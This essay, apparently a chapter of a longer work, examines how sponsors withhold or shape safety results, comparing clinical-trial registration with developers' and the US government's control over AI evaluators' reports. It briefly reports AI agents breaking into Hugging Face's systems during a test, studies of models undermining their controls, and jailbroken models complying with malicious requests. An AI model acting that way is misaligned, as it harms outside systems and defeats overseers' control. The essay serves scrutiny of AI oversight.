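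Companies' odds of reporting results on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjustment for other differences between the trials. US government bodies did worst, with 31 per cent on time, though they sponsored only 194 of the trials. A government that makes publication a condition of its AI grants may not be the best body to police its own compliance.

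Results missing from the register may still have been released elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials with completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Only 46 per cent had results in the register, but researchers had released results somewhere, if only in an abstract or on a poster, for 81 per cent within five years. Counting only the results in the register therefore overstates how many were withheld, though a conference poster is harder to find than a register entry.

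The newest official figure comes from the FDA, which wrote on 30 March 2026 to more than 2,200 companies and researchers whose 3,000 or so trials seemed to lack required results. By the FDA's analysis, 29.6 per cent of the trials most likely to fall under the law had no results on the register, compared with 36 per cent in DeVito and colleagues' data. The lower figure doesn't establish progress, because the two analyses selected trials differently and the FDA didn't disclose what period its figure covers, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

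DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement probably explained poor compliance, and the FDA still moves slowly. It first sends a pre-notice inviting the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency may issue a formal notice, impose a fine or both, according to the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*. When a campaign group petitioned for fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but began publishing the pre-notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

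Outsiders have done some of the policing instead. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials and names their sponsors. The campaign group behind the petition, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, used the site's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records, and its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose. The group was assessing its own campaign, and some of the sponsors might have caught up anyway. Still, exposure plausibly led to prevention here, and that exposure depended on a register that listed the trials with no results.

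A duty to publish can cover few of the trials whose results are missing. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, the universities had 1,468 trials without results on the US register in October 2020. Only four of those trials fell under the US reporting law.

### Registration in advance

Suppose a developer says that an update makes its model more honest, and researchers test this with 20 separate measures. Even if the update does nothing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one measure will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level, assuming the measures are independent. Researchers who name their primary outcome, the main measure of success, before they start can't quietly replace it with a measure that happened to show a difference. Medical journals can give researchers an incentive to do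 this. Since 2005 a leading committee of editors has required registration before the first patient enrols as a condition of publication, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* notes.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart research trials of drugs and dietary supplements, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

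Withheld trials can't easily explain this, because researchers nearly always publish trials of that size. The choice of outcome might explain it. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials might have counted as successes, not far from the old rate of 57 per cent.

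But registration began around 2000, so anything else that changed then could explain the data equally well. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show causation. Routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Their list of trials suggests another cause. About half of the older trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to change than the rate of deaths and heart attacks that most of the later trials counted. This can't be the only cause, though, because about half of the older trials that counted deaths or serious illness also found a benefit.

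Very large trials also commonly disappoint. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33. By comparison, the old success rate in heart research looks suspiciously high. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall, but 55 trials can't show how much. The heart trials' sponsor was a public institute, and industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, so the heart study is better evidence about researchers' general preference for positive results than about pressure from any one sponsor.

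A register entry also does little good unless someone compares it with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with its protocol or, if they couldn't find one from before the trial, with its register entry. The papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without disclosing that these had been added, an average of more than five per trial.

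The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journals a correction letter for each. The journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the team accused them of breaching.

Goldacre and colleagues made no claims about motive, so their count doesn't show that sponsors caused the switches. Exposing a switch can also take a lot of work. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours, and even then the correction often never reached the journal's readers.

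### How much of this transfers to AI safety

Selective release distorts the evidence on chatbots in the same way as the evidence on drugs, but the rules would be harder to apply to chatbots, partly because they change faster. A drug stays the same from one trial to the next, so reviewers can combine studies done years apart. If a developer updates its model every few months, the 40 studies in the example might cover a dozen versions with different deception rates. Readers could still tell from a register that 30 studies were missing, but they could infer much less about the results. The one-year deadline in US law would also be far too long, since the developer might have withdrawn the model by then. A deadline of weeks would suit a simple safety test better.

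Much AI safety research is also exploratory. The researchers at the NIST exercise in Virginia couldn't have listed in advance the ways they would find past the safeguards. Registration needn't forbid such work. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change. A group could register the model, the funder and the general aim, and commit to a primary outcome only when testing a definite claim.

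But cheating on registration would be easier in AI safety research than in drug trials. A drug trial needs patients and an ethics committee, both of which leave dated records. Someone with access to a model can run a test in an afternoon, look at the result, and then register the study as if it hadn't started. The developer's server logs might show the true date, but the developer may be the sponsor with something to hide.

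Enforcement is the harder problem. Drug companies need the FDA's permission to sell, and the agency can demand more studies after approval. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* that companies had completed this follow-up work for nearly nine in ten of the drugs in one study and published most of the results. But hundreds of follow-up studies of drugs and devices are behind schedule, according to Hilzenrath (2026) in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*. AI developers in the United States and Britain generally don't need a regulator to approve trial results before they release a model, so regulators have no comparable permission to withhold. Journal editors also have less power over AI researchers, who can post papers online and find readers without them.

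That leaves funders, who could require registration before making the first payment and publication before making the last. This would work best where the funder has no stake in the results, because a sponsor that would rather not see them published is unlikely to enforce a duty to publish.

AI safety also has no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, and few of its researchers register studies in advance. Nobody can therefore measure how many results go unreported, as DeVito and colleagues did for clinical trials, or tell whether sponsors withhold a tenth of AI safety studies or most of them. Public lists of grants, such as ARIA's for its Safeguarded AI programme, could serve as a partial register of externally funded work, but they would miss in-house research and commissioned evaluations, where the sponsor often has the most control over what is published.

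## AI developers as sponsors: who decides what evaluators publish

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a test. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating why. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. But METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models, more than the largest grant from AISI's Challenge Fund. OpenAI also supplied the records the researchers studied, so it was still their sponsor.

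### How access binds an unpaid evaluator

A firm that depends on a developer's fees has an obvious reason to keep the developer happy, but an unpaid evaluator has a reason too. People read its reports because it has seen things other outsiders haven't, such as an unreleased model or the logs of an incident. If the developer stops inviting it, it can test only public models, which anyone else can also test. Its donors may then start to wonder what they are paying for, and its best staff may leave. The developer doesn't have to threaten the evaluator for it to feel this pressure. Zingales described much the same bargain between companies and the economists who need their data.

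In an unusually frank footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this affected judgment calls while they were drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure is harder to resist than the financial pressure on a consultant, who presumably knows it is wrong to soften a finding to keep a fee. An evaluator who softens one to be invited to future investigations can believe that the public benefits, and may even be right.

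Evaluators who depend on a developer for access can still challenge it. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back when they raised questions in their first private report about how it had put the data together. When they noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Their complaints worked probably because OpenAI needed a credible outside account of a very public failure. An evaluator investigating a problem that nobody has heard of would have less bargaining power.

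Few companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that loses one can't easily replace it. Reuters reported in October that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The aim is to keep secrets from reaching a rival. If the rule applied to whole organisations, though, each evaluator would depend entirely on one developer during the assessment.

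Refusing payment still removes one source of pressure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture could survive without access to Claude far more easily than METR could without access to any developer's models. But the fee and the commercial partnership could still influence what Accenture writes in its report.

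### FrontierMath and the undisclosed sponsor

The best-known case of a developer's hidden sponsorship involved a test of mathematical ability rather than safety. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The following month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. After that announcement, Epoch disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians hadn't known.

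Epoch said its contract prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time OpenAI announced o3. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, conceded in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. It had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Epoch held back some material so it could check OpenAI's scores itself.

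Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. When the company released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10 per cent. The difference from the December score isn't evidence of cheating, since OpenAI had tested a different model in December and given it more computing power. But readers who saw the December score had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had cheated if they thought the company had never seen the test.

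Epoch needed the right to say from the start who was paying and who had access to the problems. A duty to publish would have made no difference here, because Epoch did publish its paper.

### Four arrangements from 2026

METR and Redwood obtained something close to that right for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI agreed at the start that they could publish a general description of the scope and terms of their work. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and earlier incidents during training. The researchers wrote their own conclusions within those limits, and changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

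OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. Some of its cuts were tiny, such as part of a name that one agent had given itself, but others removed evidence. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. The researchers paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets so that readers could tell which words were the agents' own.

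When OpenAI cut something from the report, the researchers and the company tried to agree on how to describe what was missing. The researchers also state at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them describe it, they could have worded this statement differently to warn readers.

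METR and Redwood had much weaker terms in a second project at OpenAI the same summer. Each had one researcher there from 21 July to 11 August to pilot embedded evaluation, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA, the Singapore news channel, reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

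The two projects overlapped in time and involved the same organisations, so OpenAI can't have been following a fixed rule about what evaluators may disclose. Security may have justified leaving detail out of the pilot's summary, but merely stating that OpenAI had made redactions would probably not have helped an attacker.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says the nonprofit's access isn't comparable to an employee's.

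Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can tell the public if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

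Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish independent conclusions, but that OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence made public. OpenAI also promised not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable.

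Apollo also accepted an unusual condition on interviews, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its findings. The condition protects OpenAI from having an engineer's offhand mistake published as fact. But if an engineer tells Apollo about a problem that left no written trace, OpenAI decides whether the public hears the details.

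METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but METR and OpenAI hadn't yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but if Goodfire might one day want to sell, it has an extra reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

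Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in the matter. The objection is still fair, because a developer that negotiates with each evaluator separately can learn which ones will accept less favourable terms.

Anthropic's terms depend on whether it has worked with the evaluator before. It told Reuters it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it knows that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learn how its models work. Of the terms compared here, only Anthropic's terms for new firms give a developer an explicit right to approve a report.

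The distinction makes some sense, because a new evaluator is more likely to misread a result or publish a secret by accident. But it could also reward evaluators for pleasing the company they judge, since a new one would have to earn its freedom to publish. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to the company would also have the weakest right to publish. In October Anthropic was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

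METR recently examined, under an unpaid agreement, whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Even with an evaluator it knew, Anthropic was able to review and edit the summary. Tom's Guide notes that METR disclosed this and approved the final text. METR could therefore have rejected any change, but Anthropic's staff could still propose wording for a public judgment of their own product.

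| | Payment | Scope | Redaction right | May evaluators disclose redactions? | Developer's approval over conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face report (METR and Redwood) | None; about $400,000 in model credits | One incident, within dates OpenAI set | Any non-public information | Yes, in agreed wording, plus a general statement on importance | None; OpenAI gave comments |
| July–August pilot at OpenAI (METR and Redwood) | METR's policy is to take none | Internal systems, with code, documents and some staff | Sensitive information in the public summary | No, not independently | None reported; public version limited to a broad summary |
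| OpenAI's November agreements | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers its computing | Separate tasks for each of four assessors | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Transluce and Apollo can explain how redactions affected their conclusions | None over Transluce's or Apollo's; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
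| Anthropic's terms | Accenture paid; METR's Opus 5.5 review unpaid | Under negotiation in October for Accenture | Known evaluators decide what to publish | Not addressed in Anthropic's reply to Reuters | None for known evaluators; approval of reports by new ones |

### The negotiations in October

Both developers had publicly promised more than this. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

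Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may be accurate for some. The policy for new evaluators that Anthropic described to Reuters is a form of editorial control. OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. The November agreements support this for Transluce and Apollo, but they don't show what OpenAI had asked for six weeks earlier.

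Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that developers already use with some evaluators. Under such a contract, an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. This clause is normal in business, and a firm that repairs a bank's computers has no need to publish what it finds there. But an evaluator's product is the publication, so if "confidential" covers whatever the developer hasn't already made public, a clause written to protect secrets could let the developer veto publication.

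Evaluators set out minimum conditions in an open letter in September, asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators also argued, apparently in the same letter, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. The letter gives evaluators a common position, but each still negotiates alone, and a developer can choose one that asks for less.

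The request for protection from retaliation looked more pressing after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and argue that such terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all, given what Altman had promised, and says nobody had a good answer.

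Balesni's recollection is about the company's attitude to evaluators and doesn't settle whether he or the others broke a rule. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, because a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage others from talking to evaluators. That seems likely, because employees already have reasons to hold back, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that they may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators can't see them. A retaliation clause that covered only evaluators would not protect the employees who answer their questions.

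### Trade secrets and editorial independence

Developers have a reasonable case for some control over what evaluators publish. An embedded evaluator might see training methods that cost a great deal to develop, and could accidentally reveal them to a rival. If developers could not prevent the publication of such details, they would show evaluators less. The Hugging Face investigation supports this argument. OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which it would hardly have done if they had been free to post them all online. By accepting some limits on what they could publish, the researchers learned much more about what had happened.

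A report can often omit a secret without much harm to the finding. A reader can understand why agents joined an attack from a paraphrase of their reasoning, without knowing each agent's full name. Omission is a bigger problem when the secret is itself the evidence. Among other claims, Apollo will test whether OpenAI's training didn't give its models a reason to subvert their controls. To disprove this claim, Apollo might have to describe the exercises that rewarded subversion and how often they did so. Those exercises are also among the things a competitor would most like to copy. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

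So the wording of the redaction right matters a great deal. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a right to redact "any non-public information" could cover nearly the whole report. In the Hugging Face case, the researchers relied on OpenAI's restraint and on their own right to say that something important had been removed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. Apollo's agreement narrows the right somewhat by ruling out cuts made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

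That condition is hard to enforce, though. A developer that wanted to suppress an awkward finding would say that the evidence was a trade secret, and very often this would be true. The evaluator has seen the material and can judge whether the excuse is honest, but it needs someone to appeal to. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings, so it can compare them with the public report, which ordinary readers can't do, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment.

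The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is much broader than a redaction right because it applies whether or not a result contains a trade secret. This category isn't minor, since some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but couldn't publish the result. OpenAI may not want to reveal what it is building, for normal commercial reasons, but outsiders have no other way to test a model it hasn't released.

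Developers can also protect secrets without changing the report's text. They can supervise evaluators, require them to use company devices, vet them and impose a waiting period before they work for a competitor. OpenAI used supervision and company devices in its summer pilot. The more such measures limit what information gets out, the weaker the case for broad control over the report. But supervision may make employees speak less freely.

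### What a disclosed redaction tells a reader

OpenAI says evaluators have the right to disclose major redactions. This right lets them point out particular gaps, and it also means that if they report no important cuts, their silence is some evidence that there were none. In the summer pilot, evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions, so their silence wasn't evidence either way, and readers of that summary had no way to tell whether OpenAI had cut nothing or half a page.

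The right to disclose also discourages cuts, because a developer that wants the benefit of an independent assessment won't want it to open with "OpenAI removed material important to our conclusions." That may have helped keep the cuts to the Hugging Face report modest, although outsiders can't test this.

Readers can't tell from such a notice whether the missing evidence would support a higher or a lower figure. Suppose an embedded evaluator carries out the deception study from earlier, counts the doubtful conversations as deceptive and reports a rate of 15 per cent. The developer leaves the figure in but redacts the conversations as confidential. The evaluator notes that it stands by its conclusion and that readers can't check the doubtful cases. All of this is honest, but a reader who suspects that the evaluator was too harsh, and that the real figure is nearer 6 per cent, can't find out.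 Neither can a reader who suspects that the evaluator missed another 50 cases.

Readers must also trust the evaluator to judge what is important. The opening statement of the Hugging Face report refers to information important to the researchers' own conclusions. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the missing passages and so cared about different gaps. The problem is worse if the developer helps decide which redactions count as "major", a word OpenAI didn't define in its reply to Reuters.

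A redaction notice also covers only text that a developer removed, not what the evaluator chose not to write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about future access influenced their drafting, and they changed the report's tone after hearing from OpenAI. Even if they are right that OpenAI redacted nothing else important, the report could be gentler than it would otherwise have been. Readers know about these influences only because the researchers volunteered the information. As a partial remedy, evaluators could deposit a draft with an outside body before the developer sees it, so that the body could compare it with the published version. This would not reveal self-censorship that happened before the first draft.

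Limiting what an evaluator examines can keep findings out of a report, much as redaction does. Transluce plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The list will show readers some of the questions that went unanswered, but it can't include records that Transluce didn't know existed.

### Whether the audit laws require publication

All of these terms come from voluntary agreements. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September commits them to independent evaluation, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Three pieces of US legislation go further in specifying who must be assessed or who may carry out an assessment, but they do much less to determine what the public can read.

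California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply to the state for recognition as independent verification organisations, bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* explains that the law doesn't oblige any developer to obtain an evaluation. A developer can therefore avoid an embarrassing published finding by not commissioning an evaluation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. OpenAI supported both bills, which require it to disclose little.

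Illinois's SB 315 has more force. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must hire a competent and financially independent third party to audit them every year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which need not involve a new test of a model. The law also requires developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could fulfil that part by publishing its policy on evaluators without publishing any evaluator's findings.

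The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require an assessment of the largest developers every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the assessors, who would check that developers were reducing catastrophic risks.

*Key Institutional Considerations* compares these laws and lists no duty to publish the findings of either the Illinois audit or the proposed federal assessment. The comparison covers only their main provisions, so the detailed text could still contain a publication clause. But developers, evaluators and the public would be unwise to assume that the findings of a mandatory audit will be published.

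Mandatory audits could still make it easier for evaluators to publish, because a developer that must let an auditor in every year can't punish a critical report by ending outside scrutiny altogether. It could still punish that auditor by choosing another next time, since under the Illinois law the developer hires the auditor. Requiring financial independence doesn't remove that threat, for the same reason that refusing OpenAI's money didn't free METR from worrying about whether it would be invited back. Pooling the funding and having someone other than the developer assign the evaluator would address the threat more directly.

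*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a compromise on publication that a legislature could adopt. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential material, and a regulator or court would see it if the developer needed to take corrective action. The public would receive a formal statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. The oversight body could check this statement against the full report, which no outsider could do for OpenAI's 61-page report. Readers would know whether a developer passed but would still have to take most of the evidence on trust.

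## Governments as sponsors: how an agency can stop publication

A government that employs evaluators can tell them not to publish, whereas a developer has to negotiate for the right to cut something from an outside evaluator's report. In June 2026, US officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main tester of AI models, not to publish. The centre is a small unit of NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

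### The assessments before June 2026

The centre used to publish detailed results about named models, some of them damning. NIST (2025) reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the US models tested. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* later covered another Chinese model, and NIST reports that the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

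Bad results for Chinese models suit the US government, so these reports reveal little about how it would treat a bad result for an American one. The centre also tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A published finding that an American model was dangerous could help a foreign regulator argue for such regulation, so the centre has a reason to hesitate before publishing one.

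That spring it became harder even to find out that some tests existed. On 5 May the Department of Commerce announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before releasing them. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Anyone can confirm that the page is gone, but the claim that White House officials ordered its removal comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

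The centre was also losing its leaders. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. These changes don't prove that anyone tried to alter a finding, but a director who can be removed within days would find it hard to refuse an instruction, as would an acting director who also runs NIST.

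### The June instruction

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required the administration to design a framework for government testing of advanced AI models. The order asks developers to submit these models voluntarily up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

About a week later the Wall Street Journal, citing only unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. The report, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. In her quoted statement, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but neither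 confirmed nor denied the instruction. The halt affected only publication, and the centre kept testing models internally.

Later accounts often treat the instruction as established but add little independent support. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites press reports, including the Journal's, as evidence of the instruction.

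The halt was either partial or temporary, because the centre released two more assessments in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, is dated 8 July and was published on 17 July. The accompanying summary, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at the time of its release. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

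A week later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The two institutes had Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

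### Questions from Congress

In a letter on 13 August, Khanna asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports, but his main complaint was that its latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship. The public summaries are consistent with this, since the DeepSeek summary includes such a finding and those for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't.

The centre may have had an innocent reason for not reporting censorship results. The Kimi K3 assessment was preliminary and covered only cyberattacks, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. But the GLM-5.2 summary doesn't show whether the centre left out a censorship result or never tested for censorship. Khanna pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan directs the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and "as appropriate, publish" the evaluations. The phrase "as appropriate"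 lets officials decide whether to publish.

Members of Congress have had trouble getting answers from the department in general. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that Commerce hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint concerns the whole department rather than the AI centre. Khanna and Lofgren were both in the House minority, so neither could issue a subpoena alone.

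### Whether publication has resumed

On 8 November, the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* stated that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". It also reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it didn't name. Its sources for this were two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. Other outlets ran the same article, including PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), so their versions aren't separate confirmation. The White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

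The centre released two assessments in July and revised the second on 12 August, so the claim about publishing is too sweeping if it means that nothing has appeared since June. The agency was probably right about the months just before its article, because no newer assessment of a particular model seems to have appeared by late November.

Other kinds of work have continued to come out. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. The company Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre, and tested about 30 models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models often answered even when they recognised that a question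 could have a dangerous use. But the company published these results, and it presumably has commercial reasons to publish. The centre itself released draft guidance on how to test models but, it seems, not the results of its own recent tests.

Without a public list of tests, outsiders also can't judge how many results are missing. The administration completed the new testing framework in August but still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

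### A study NIST never released

NIST had left AI research unpublished before, including the report on its 2024 exercise in Virginia, where researchers looked for ways past AI systems' safeguards. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes the report as one of several AI documents the agency withheld.

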